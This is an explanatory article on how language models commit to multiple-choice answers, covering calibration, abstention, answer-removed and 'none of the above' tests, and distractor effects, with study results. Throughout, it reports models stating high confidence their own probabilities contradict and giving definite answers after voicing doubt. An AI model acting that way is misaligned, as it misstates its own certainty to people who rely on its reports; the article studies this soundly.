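# Forced commitment and false certainty in language models answering multiple-choice questions

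## What are forced commitment and false certainty?

Forced commitment and false certainty are two faults in how large language models answer multiple-choice questions. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on a great deal of text and writes a reply piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Forced commitment means picking one option despite signs of doubt, when abstaining or reporting the doubt was possible and better. False certainty means expressing high confidence in an answer when other evidence from the same model shows uncertainty. Either fault can occur whether the answer is right or wrong. "Doubt" here refers to observable patterns, such as probability spread over several options or an answer that changes between attempts, and implies nothing about inner experience.

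Multiple-choice questions matter mainly because researchers use them so much. The format dates from an American reading test of 1914, and it suits the testing of language models, as it suited schools, because it is easy to score. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, report that 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's published evaluation of GPT-4 were multiple-choice, and estimate that only about 7% of the queries people send to ChatGPT ask it to judge or compare answers. The format is therefore closer to a laboratory test than to ordinary use. Its advantage is that all the alternatives are listed, so researchers can see how a model divides probability among them.

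### An invented item

The following item is invented, and so is every figure that goes with it.

> A 34-year-old has had a dry cough for five weeks, ever since a cold. The chest X-ray is normal. What is the most likely cause?
>
> - A. Post-infectious cough
> - B. Asthma
> - C. Postnasal drip
> - D. Acid reflux

A model gives A a probability of 0.38, B 0.33, C 0.21 and D 0.08.

Exam writers call the opening facts the stem and the question that follows them, just before the options, the lead line. The key is the option the test counts as correct (here, A), and the rest are distractors. ACVIM's *Question-Writing Guidelines* (2025), for examinations in veterinary internal medicine, call for wrong answers that look correct to less knowledgeable candidates. An item-writing guide on the website of UCNS, a US certification body in neurology, requires all options to be plausible. An option is defensible,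 and not just plausible, if an informed person could argue for it. Option B is close to defensible because the stem doesn't say whether the patient wheezes or coughs more at night. *Trusting Your Test Results*, a guide for medical educators, recommends using distractors that are plausible but clearly incorrect, and reviewing any that examinees choose nearly as often as the key.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

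The figures for the cough item are option probabilities. Before a model writes each token (a word or a piece of one), it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Researchers take the probabilities of the four answer letters at the point where the answer is due and rescale them to sum to one. If the raw values were 0.19, 0.165, 0.105 and 0.04, which add up to 0.5, rescaling would double each of them. It would also discard the other half of the probability, which the model had assigned to tokens such as a line break or the first word of an explanation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that a reading at the first token does not capture the probability of the final answer when a model reasons in writing before it chooses. Some developers also withhold the probabilities. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) could obtain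 them for OpenAI's GPT-4o but not for its later GPT-5.

Stated confidence is easier to get, because the researcher only has to ask the model how sure it is, and the model replies in words or with a number. However, models tend to repeat the same few numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), the open model Qwen3-32B classified film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight different confidence values over the whole dataset, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. A reply of "95% sure" may therefore reflect the model's tendency to give that number as much as the question it was asked.

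The remaining method, sampling consistency, asks the model the same question repeatedly and measures how often the most frequent answer appears, without using the model's reports about itself. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most frequent answer appears in 6 of 10 replies, so the consistency is 0.6. A model that answered the cough item directly, with the usual randomness in its choice of tokens, would pick A in about 38 replies out of 100 and B in about 33. With the randomness off, it would pick A every time, and its consistency would be perfect even though the probabilities had not changed. The measure is therefore informative only when the sampling is random.

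A model's stated confidence and its option probabilities can differ widely. On medical questions from which Tahermazandarani and colleagues had deleted the correct option, the small open model LLaMA-3-8B stated an average confidence of about 0.97, while the average option probability of its chosen answers was 0.28. An even spread across the four options would give each 0.25. Researchers have not settled which measure deserves more trust. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reach opposite conclusions, and finds that which measure looks better can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

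Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model should be right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Researchers often summarise departures from this ideal as the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so nobody can tell from the cough item alone whether 0.38 is well calibrated. If it is, the model's first choice should be right on about 38 of a hundred items like it.

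Abstention means declining to pick a substantive option. A test may allow it by offering "I don't know" or "none of the above", but only the second is a claim about the options. For the cough item, "I don't know" would be a fair reply, while "none of the above" would be false because the correct answer is listed.

### The two failures, together and apart

Suppose the instructions allow "I don't know", and a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. The model writes that asthma is nearly as likely as a post-infectious cough and that the history is not enough to decide between them, but it still answers "A". This is forced commitment because the model could have answered "I don't know" and its own text gives a reason to do so. With a 0.38 probability of being correct, "A" is more likely to be wrong than right.

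Now suppose the model replies "A, 95% sure". This is false certainty, because the 95% doesn't match the option probabilities and very likely doesn't match repeated samples either. If the model could abstain, as before, the reply has both faults. False certainty can also occur alone. If an exam requires an answer to every question and doesn't penalize errors, the model is right to choose A, and its only fault is claiming to be 95% sure.

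A bare "A" is harder to classify. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026), a study of how models interpret other people's motives, has a useful scale. Favouring one explanation as the most plausible scores 2 out of 3, because under its scoring rules choosing the best possibility "does not establish near-certainty". An unqualified statement scores 3, which seems fair for free prose. But when a test permits only a letter, the letter shows which answer the model chose, not how confident it was, so it would be wrong to count it as false certainty.

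Real models show the same separation. Tahermazandarani and colleagues ran an answer-removed test, which deletes the correct option so that the right response is to abstain or reject the options. In 500 medical questions, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 80.8% of them, but only 18.6% of its replies were wrong with a stated confidence above 0.8. For Mistral-7B, an older and much smaller model, the figures were 76.2% and 76.0%, so nearly every wrong choice came with high confidence. The GPT-5 result needs some care, because a stated confidence of 0.75 falls below the cut-off but still expresses fair confidence. GPT-5's stated confidence averaged 0.69.

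*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, found a similar split in forecasts rather than exam questions. Twelve models were asked whether a share would close higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin flip, and could decline to answer. Given a full panel of market indicators, they made a call 54.0% of the time, but made a confident call, at least 15 percentage points away from 50%, only 7.5% of the time. Aggarwal considers declining the correct action and so treats every call as a failure. This is debatable, because a client who hears "52% likely to rise" learns nearly as much about the model's uncertainty as one who hears a refusal. By the definition used here, telling the client about that uncertainty largely excuses the choice.

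Both faults differ from an ordinary confident mistake. If the model instead gave C a probability of 0.96 on the cough item, picked C in almost every sample and stated 96%, it would be wrong, but it would not have overridden or hidden any doubt. The problem would be a false belief, and the remedy would be better information. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose testing such cases by rephrasing the question, without adding hints, to see whether any version brings out the correct answer. If none does, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach. If one does, the model had access to the fact but misapplied it. In *Trust Me, I’m Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) describe errors of the second type, in which a model that can answer a question correctly and consistently gives a wrong answer with high certainty after a trivial change to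 the prompt. Whether these errors are false certainty depends on what counts as evidence of doubt, because varying the wording would reveal doubt but repeating the identical prompt would not.

### When commitment is a fault

When a model must answer and wrong answers carry no penalty, choosing the most likely option is best. On the cough item that option is A, and refusing to answer would give up a 38% chance of a mark. Commitment becomes a failure when the model could have abstained and that would have been better, or when the user doesn't learn of the model's doubt.

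Whether abstaining is better than answering depends on the penalty for an error. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, answering is better only above 50% confidence, and this threshold rises with the penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty, which was up to 100 times the reward for a correct answer, and found that the models almost never abstained. On a benchmark of very hard exam questions, the average stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was about 0.51. With penalties of ten or more, its decisions to answer or abstain agreed with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. This is one of the clearest cases of forced commitment in the literature, because the model had itself reported its doubt as a number.

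However, models sometimes abstain on questions they could answer better than chance. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models on questions where they had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. Their average accuracy was about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Under a scoring rule with only a small penalty for errors, the models would have scored higher by answering.

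A separate problem is that a model's doubt may not reach the user, and the model is not always the cause. A hospital program might extract the letter from the reply to the cough item and discard the sentences about asthma, so the doctor sees only "A". In other cases, the model never puts its doubt into the text. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a visibility problem, in which a model's internal state can carry signs that its reasoning is fragile while its answer is fluent and confident. The paper's training scheme penalizes a wrong answer more heavily if it comes without a warning, which is a sensible ranking for anyone who has to act on the reply.

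### What researchers call them

"Forced commitment" and "false certainty" are descriptive labels, not established technical terms. The closest published term is "forced answering", which Tahermazandarani and colleagues use for the tendency to pick a plausible option when abstaining is also an option. Most related terms come from medical research, including "premature closure" in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) and "humility deficit" in *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026). *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), which studies logical consistency, uses the term "overcommitment".

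| Term | Meaning | Relation to the two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | Answering or advising when it would be safer to clarify, abstain, escalate or refuse | Close to forced commitment; in open-ended advice it can include false certainty |
| Humility deficit | The gap between how often a model finds the key and how often it abstains when the key is absent | A symptom of forced commitment, visible only over many items |
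| Unsafe confident error | A wrong answer with confidence at or above a set threshold | Overlaps with false certainty, but also covers sincere false beliefs |
| Overconfidence | Confidence that exceeds accuracy | Usually a measure over many answers; false certainty concerns a single one |
| Overcommitment | High confidence in both a statement and its negation | Neither, despite the name |

The last term can be confusing. A model overcommits in this sense if, in separate questions, it gives 0.7 to "the cause is a post-infectious cough" and 0.6 to "the cause is something else". These probabilities are incoherent because they should sum to one. A model can be coherent on this test and still force a choice on every doubtful item.

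*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Benedikt J., 2026) makes a distinction that applies across the whole table, between giving a wrong answer to an answerable question and answering a question that no one should answer. A wrong answer to the cough item is the first kind of error when the correct option, A, is present. If A is deleted, any answer is the second kind. A single confidence threshold treats the two alike, although the first requires checking the answer and the second requires checking the question.

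None of the measures in the table exactly matches either fault. Answer-removed tests record that a model picked an option when it should have abstained, whether or not it showed any doubt, so a rate of premature closure or a humility deficit will include some plain false beliefs as well as forced commitment. The count of unsafe confident errors misses some cases of false certainty. If a model replies "A, 95% sure" to the cough item, the certainty is false by the model's own probabilities, but the reply isn't counted as an error because A is the keyed answer.

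## How often do models pick an option when none is correct?

Models often pick an option when none is correct. In studies from 2026, the rate ranges from about 10% to nearly 100%. It depends heavily on the subject of the questions, the wording of the instructions and how the model can decline to answer, which sometimes matter more than the choice of model.

### How an answer-removed test works

Researchers delete the correct answer from an ordinary exam question and change nothing else. For the cough item, they would delete "post-infectious cough" and keep asthma, postnasal drip and acid reflux. They then record whether the model picks one of the remaining options. A program can do the scoring, because every remaining option is supposed to be wrong. Most studies also include intact questions, because otherwise a model that declined every question would get a perfect score.

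Studies differ in how they let the model decline. Handler and colleagues accept an empty answer. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, add "I abstain" to the options. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, replace the correct answer with "None of the above". Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, offer no such option, but they give credit if the model points out that none of the options is right or supplies the missing answer itself.

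The test is fair only if every remaining option is wrong, and deleting the keyed answer doesn't guarantee that. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, give the example of a question about a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots. The keyed ratio of toucans to parrots is 1:04, but another option, 15:60, is the same ratio. They dropped 119 of 1,237 mathematics questions from their test, 47 because of a faulty key and 72 because another option might be correct.

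Questions that ask for the best answer cause a related problem, because if researchers delete the best answer, the second best can take its place. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) estimate in *WiCkeD* that such questions make up about 20% of MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Many medical exam questions have this form, including the cough item, which asks for the most likely cause. A model that picks asthma after the correct answer is deleted may be naming the most likely cause still on the list. Handler and colleagues describe no check for such cases, but an earlier medical test of 68 questions did include one. A practising clinician reviewed every change, according to PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*.

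### Medical questions

Handler and colleagues tested five leading models between November 2025 and April 2026. Newer models have since overtaken all five. The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, which follows the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on more than 60 medical schools across Africa. They removed the correct answer from half the questions in each set, shuffled the two halves together, and instructed the models to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. On the questions with no correct answer, the models still picked an option 55–81% of the time for MedQA and 53–82% of the time for AfriMed-QA.

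| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA | Health conversations | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 82 → 66 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 74 → 48 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 73 → 34 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 68 → 47 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |

The table gives percentages, first under an ordinary prompt and then under one that stressed safety. The exam columns show how often a model picked an option when the correct one was missing. The last two columns show how often it gave advice when it should have asked for more information, expressed uncertainty, sent the person to a doctor or refused. Each exam figure is based on about 250 questions, so its margin of error is roughly six points either way. But under the ordinary prompt, each model's rates on the two exam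 sets are within four points of each other, so they probably reflect a stable tendency of the model under that prompt.

For the exam questions, the safety prompt added a rule that the model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. It ended with the sentence "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." The average rate of wrong picks fell from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Four of the models lost an average of only 1.0 percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions. Grok 3 had the largest drop in wrong picks but also lost more accuracy on them.

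The result for the other four suggests that they could partly tell the altered questions from the intact ones, but that the ordinary prompt didn't get them to act on the difference. Accuracy is an incomplete check on this, because a model loses no accuracy by abstaining on an intact question it would have got wrong anyway.

The ranking changes when the models give advice in free text. Handler and colleagues also used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores health advice against physician-written criteria, and 191 adversarial requests that physicians wrote to draw out unsafe answers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of wrong picks on the exam questions but the lowest failure rate on the adversarial requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exams but second worst on the HealthBench conversations. A model's rate of wrong picks on exam questions is therefore a poor guide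 to how it will behave with a patient.

How often the models answered too readily also depended heavily on the kind of conversation. They did so in 73–96% of cases when a question lacked important details but showed no sign of danger, and in 5–36% when it lacked details but might have been urgent. These figures depend on the judgment of GPT-5.4, which was the main grader and also came out best on the ordinary conversations. A second grader, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well.

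Cocchieri and colleagues made abstaining much more prominent in their benchmark, MedQAbstain, which removes the correct answer from standard medical questions, adds an "I abstain" option and presents the decision as one with clinical consequences. Leading models rarely chose to abstain, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the answer options. Hiding the question is a good control because a model needs no medical knowledge to recognize that it can't answer a question it hasn't read. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, are more positive about explicit abstention options and find that they encourage safe abstention more than altering the question does. Both findings can be true, because an explicit option can increase abstention and still leave it rare.

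### When "none of the above" is correct

Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" gives the question a correct answer again, as in an ordinary exam. Kadavath and colleagues tried this on language models in 2022. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) extended the test to more models and found that all but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini consistently failed to choose "none of the above" when it was right. The paper's explanation is that models may pick the least incorrect option, which in a normal exam is also the correct one.

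Tam and colleagues ran the largest version of this test, with 28 models and the MMLU questions they judged suitable. They excluded questions whose options form a sequence, because deleting the correct answer can make a neighboring option look acceptable, as when "a fetus" is deleted and "an embryo", the stage just before, remains. GPT-4o did most of the screening, but its labels matched human labels on only 72.4% of a 200-question sample, so some unsuitable questions probably remained.

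When "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, the models' scores typically fell by 30–50%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. Scores stayed close to the originals when the phrase replaced a wrong answer, so the models have trouble with it only when it is the correct choice. Students had similar trouble in a study that Tam and colleagues cite, where the average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the answer.

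The drop was smallest in mathematics and largest in subjects such as business ethics, where the paper's abstract reports a drop of 48.1% and its main text reports 66.3%. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solves a mathematics problem first and then looks for its answer in the list, so a missing answer is easy to notice. In business ethics, it has to compare the options with one another, and one of them will always look best.

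Training can change this behaviour. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on questions that included "none of the above" as an option. With their most effective method, the model's score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where that option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where it was wrong. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model choosing "none of the above" more often, whether or not it was right.

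Elhady and colleagues report a milder effect. They replaced a randomly chosen option with "none of the above", and 18 open models lost about 12 points on average across several benchmarks. One would expect a smaller loss, because the random choice usually left the correct answer in place. They also left best-answer questions unchanged.

### Ignorance and obedience

If a model couldn't answer the original question, its pick after the correct option is removed may be an ordinary mistake. Kim and Jung therefore first gave each model the intact questions three times, then looked separately at the ones it had answered correctly every time.

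The main test used 1,118 mathematics questions and newer models than those in most of this research. The prompt included the instruction "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN." A correct answer earned four points, a wrong one lost a point and abstaining scored zero. GPT-5 answered 98.3% of the original questions correctly. When the correct option was removed, it picked a wrong one on 11.6% of all questions and on 10.2% of those it had reliably solved. The corresponding rates were 20.7% and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 9.9% and 9.1% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Lack of knowledge therefore explains very little of the problem in these models, at least in mathematics.

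The rates were much higher outside mathematics. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 14.4% of the mathematics questions but on 46.5% of a 340-question set from many subjects. Among the questions in that set that it had reliably solved, the rate was 42.2%. Kim and Jung warn against treating this as a controlled comparison, because the sets also differ in size and number of options. But Tam and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

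Kim and Jung found that removing the instruction to abstain when no choice was correct, leaving only the scoring rule, raised the rate at which Gemini 3.0 Flash picked an option on reliably solved questions from 9.1% to 31.2%. Varying the penalty between half a point and two points had almost no effect, but none of these penalties was severe. With four points for a correct answer and one lost for a wrong one, answering raises the expected score whenever the model has more than a 20% chance of being right, so guessing is often reasonable when the model is unsure. This is a weak justification for guessing when the model had reliably solved the question and its answer wasn't among the options.

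GPT-5's results show how much the set-up can affect the rate of wrong picks, which was 11.6% in Kim and Jung's mathematics test but about 81% in the medical test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues. The tests covered different subjects, and the medical test let the model decline only by stating that there was insufficient information. That statement may be false for many of the questions, because the patient's history can be enough to settle the diagnosis even when the list leaves it out. A model that reads the option literally therefore has some reason to avoid it.

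Models may also pick an option because the instructions require one. Góral and colleagues tested this with sums as easy as 0 + 0, offering two wrong answers and the instruction to respond solely with A or B. GPT-4o got every sum right when the correct answer was among the options, but it never objected when both options were wrong. When the prompt included a warning that the correct answer might be missing, GPT-4o still objected in only 0.9% of cases. The same warning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's objection rate from almost zero to 99%.

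The researchers also replaced the numbers with random nouns, such as "chair" and "apple", and GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one. These models could do the sums, so following the required format explains the choice better than a belief in the answer or a close call between plausible options. The models objected more often when the researchers dropped the instruction to respond only with a letter.

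People also pick an option when none is correct, though less consistently. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers a quiz containing three questions with no correct option. The volunteers spotted two of the three on average, but 14 spotted none.

Góral and colleagues also compared versions of the same model from different stages of training. A base model is trained only to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and often also on people's preferences between answers, a step researchers call alignment. With no warning in the prompt, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B objected to 99% of the impossible sums, and the aligned version to only 16%. For the smallest general Qwen2.5 model, the rate fell from 41% to zero.

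However, the damage seems to come from particular kinds of training rather than from alignment as a whole, and later training can undo it. DeepSeekMath-7B scored 92% in its base version, 12% after instruction training, and 100% after further training on preferences. The trained version of Qwen2.5-14B did worse than the base model on the sums but not on the MMLU questions.

### Why the rate needs a baseline

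A model may abstain on questions with no correct option merely because it abstains often. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, measured this by testing eight recent models on 194 questions drawn from Arctic research papers. Each question had two versions, one with the correct answer and one with an extra distractor in its place. Both versions included the option "I abstain from answering", and each model answered each version three times.

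| Model | Abstained with the answer present | Abstained with the answer absent | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
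| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on half of the altered questions, but it abstained almost as often when the correct answer was available, so the missing answer explains little of its abstention.

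The questions are hard, so ignorance accounts for some of this, but probably not all. Judging from the paper's figures, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra found the correct answer about half the time when it was present, but abstained only 1.5% of the time when it was removed. ChatGPT Astra answered only 37% of the time when the correct answer was present, and about nine in ten of those answers were right. It still picked an option 26% of the time when the correct answer was removed. It seems to have been good at abstaining on unfamiliar topics but much worse at detecting that a list had no correct option. Models generated and checked the questions, with no review by Arctic scientists, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible.

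The baseline also depends on whether the list includes a way to decline. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on questions about long passages, using two formats. In one, each question had its own list of options that included "none of these". In the other, the researchers pooled the options for five questions, and the model had to match each question to an option or reply "none", a choice given only in the instructions. They deleted the same answers in both formats.

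With "none of these" on the list, the models answered 10–56% of the questions that had no correct answer. With the shared pool, they answered 17% to nearly 100%. The open model Qwen3-8B answered 45.7% with the option and 99.8% with the pool. The pool is a harder task in other ways too, so the option may not account for the whole difference. Ten of the eleven models also declined more of the answerable questions when they had the option. Qwen3-8B wrongly declined 18.9% of those, compared with none when it used the pool.

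### Did the models show any doubt?

An answer counts as forced commitment only if the model also shows some sign of doubt, and most of these studies report only which option the model picked. Handler and colleagues asked for a confidence figure and a short rationale with every exam answer but report results for neither, so readers can't tell how often the model picked an option despite doubting it. Cocchieri and colleagues also collected stated confidence, so their design can in principle distinguish hesitant picks from confident ones.

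Tam and colleagues examined option probabilities for GPT-4o-mini. When "none of the above" was correct, the probability of the option the model chose was on average only 0.03 lower than on the original questions. By this measure, the missing answer hardly raised the model's doubt. But the models in this study reasoned in writing before they chose, and that reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model gives a letter. The probability could easily fail to reflect an earlier doubt.

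When Góral and colleagues warned models that the right answer might be missing, GPT-4o assigned more probability to its responses and GPT-4o-mini assigned less. A warning can thus change how sure a model appears without making it more likely to object.

Two results on small open models come closer to true forced commitment. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B chose "none of the above" only 3.2% of the time when it was correct, and mostly preferred well-known names. The paper describes this behaviour as confident but wrong, yet it reports a confidence of 0.53, which looks more like doubt. In the test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B expressed near certainty in options that had little more than an even share of its probability, which amounts to both forced commitment and false certainty.

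The most direct evidence comes from outside multiple choice. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that no one could answer properly as written. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some leave out a necessary fact. One example gives a dog's prescription as 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. A reply passes if it points out the gap, requests the missing fact or amounts to "I don't know." Another model graded the replies, and its grades matched human labels in 88% of a sample.

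Abstention varied widely, from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost none on a medical set with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average and often invented the missing fact. This fits the theory that giving credit only for correct answers teaches models to guess. The finding may not apply to today's reasoning models, since both models tested were early open ones, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on most of the Arctic questions at a high reasoning setting.

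When Kirichenko and colleagues had the judge read the reasoning models' chains of thought as well as their final replies, they found many more expressions of uncertainty in the chains of thought. The models had expressed doubt and then given a definite answer anyway, which is forced commitment in the full sense.

However, the reasoning chains are an imperfect measure of doubt. When the judge took them into account, it also counted more abstentions on questions the models were right to answer, so some of the hesitation had nothing to do with flaws in the questions. This was especially true of s1.1, a reasoning model designed to write "Wait" and criticise its own work at length.

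## Do plausible distractors cause the errors?

Plausible distractors cause some of the errors. Models become less accurate when researchers add options or swap in harder ones, and reordering the same options changes some answers. There is much less evidence that plausibility itself leads to forced commitment, because few studies both grade the distractors by plausibility and let the model decline to answer.

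### The arithmetic of option probabilities

A language model computes a raw score for every token it could write next, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

probability of an option = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the options

Suppose the key scores 2.0 and each of three distractors scores 0. The key then gets 7.39 out of a total of 10.39, a probability of 0.71. The table shows how the probabilities change when one or two distractors are strong, scoring 1.8, and when the key is then removed.

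| Options | Key | Each strong distractor | Each weak distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, three weak distractors | 0.71 | – | 0.10 |
| Key, one strong, two weak | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Key, two strong, one weak | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Two strong, one weak, no key | – | 0.46 | 0.08 |

The key's score is the same in the first three rows, and it always ranks first. Its probability halves only because the other options receive a larger share. A model that always writes its most probable letter would get all three versions right, while one that samples letters according to their probabilities would miss the third version 64% of the time. The key's lead of 0.2 is also small enough that a change in wording or order could reverse it.

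The last row is relevant to tests that remove the correct answer. Removing it raises the probability of each strong distractor from 0.30 to 0.46, although the model has no new evidence for that distractor. The probabilities depend only on how the options' scores compare, and would stay the same if every score fell by 5, so they cannot show whether any option is true.

Nineteen weak distractors, each with a score of 0, would cut the key's probability to 0.28, but the key would still be seven times as likely as any one of them. A single strong distractor, however, can become more likely than the key. This assumes that adding an option doesn't change the other options' scores. In practice a model reads the whole list before it answers, so a new option can change those scores, and only experiments can show how much.

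### Adding distractors to medical questions

Guo and colleagues ran such an experiment in *CLEAR*, the study that introduced the term "humility deficit". They tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and 15 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The questions came from Indian medical entrance exams, from MedQA, and from a series in the JAMA medical journals that presents real cases with the question "What would you do next?"

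Each question appeared in three versions, which paired the correct answer with one, two or three distractors. MedQA questions also had a version with four. The distractors were drawn at random from the question's own wrong options. In a parallel set, "None of the Above" replaced the correct answer, so models had to reject every distractor to be right. The table shows averages over the 17 models when they answered without written reasoning.

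| | One distractor | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the key, entrance exams | 74.6% | 65.4% | 59.3% |
| Found the key, MedQA | 76.6% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Found the key, journal cases | 71.1% | 59.3% | 52.5% |
| Rejected all options, entrance exams | 57.0% | 41.6% | 32.1% |
| Rejected all options, MedQA | 64.8% | 47.7% | 38.4% |
| Rejected all options, journal cases | 55.8% | 36.8% | 26.0% |
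| Random guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Both abilities decline with each added distractor, but the last row shows that some decline is inevitable, because a lucky guess is less likely when the list is longer. We can correct for this by rescaling the results so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. From one distractor to three, corrected accuracy falls only from 0.53 to 0.49 on MedQA and from 0.42 to 0.37 on the journal cases. Most of the average drop in accuracy is therefore what we would expect from the lower chance of guessing correctly.

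The drop in abstention is harder to explain away. On the journal cases, the corrected figure fell from 0.12 to 0.01, so with three distractors the models chose "None of the Above" hardly more often than a random guesser would. GPT-5.2 did better than average but showed the same pattern. Between one distractor and three, its accuracy on those cases fell 11.5 points, from 90.0% to 78.5%, while its abstention fell 33.1 points, from 83.8% to 50.7%.

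The softmax may explain this. "None of the Above" has to outscore every distractor, so each added distractor is another option that could score higher. A listed correct answer faces the same competition, but details in the patient's history support it directly, while nothing in the history points to "None of the Above". Guo and colleagues did not look at option probabilities, so this explanation is untested.

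The humility deficit is the gap between the two measures. With three distractors, it averaged 26.5 points on the journal cases. It grew with model size in some families. Among the Llama models, it was 0.4 points at 1 billion parameters, 9.8 at 8 billion and 35.5 at 70 billion. Guo and colleagues conclude that larger models gain accuracy without gaining comparable caution.

However, the smallest Llama has almost no deficit because it scored at about chance on both tests. A model can get a small deficit by guessing, so the deficit is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. The trend also doesn't hold for the two OpenAI models, since GPT-5.2 had a smaller deficit than the older GPT-4o (27.8 points against 39.4). The paper's discussion describes GPT-5.2 as having the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but in the paper's results it had the highest rate of the 17 on the journal cases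 with three distractors and one of the four highest on the other two sets.

The wording of the option made a large difference. On the journal cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. The models as a group chose "I need assistance" over a single wrong answer 36% of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 50%. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which models are least willing to choose the option that gives them the least authority. Familiarity could also explain this order, since exams often include "None of the Above" as a correct answer and rarely include a request for help.

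In a further test, the models could choose from three distractors, "None of the Above" and "I don't know". They were instructed to choose "None of the Above" if they could confidently rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they were not certain. They chose "I don't know" only 5–9% of the time, depending on the question set, and picked a wrong answer 52–71% of the time.

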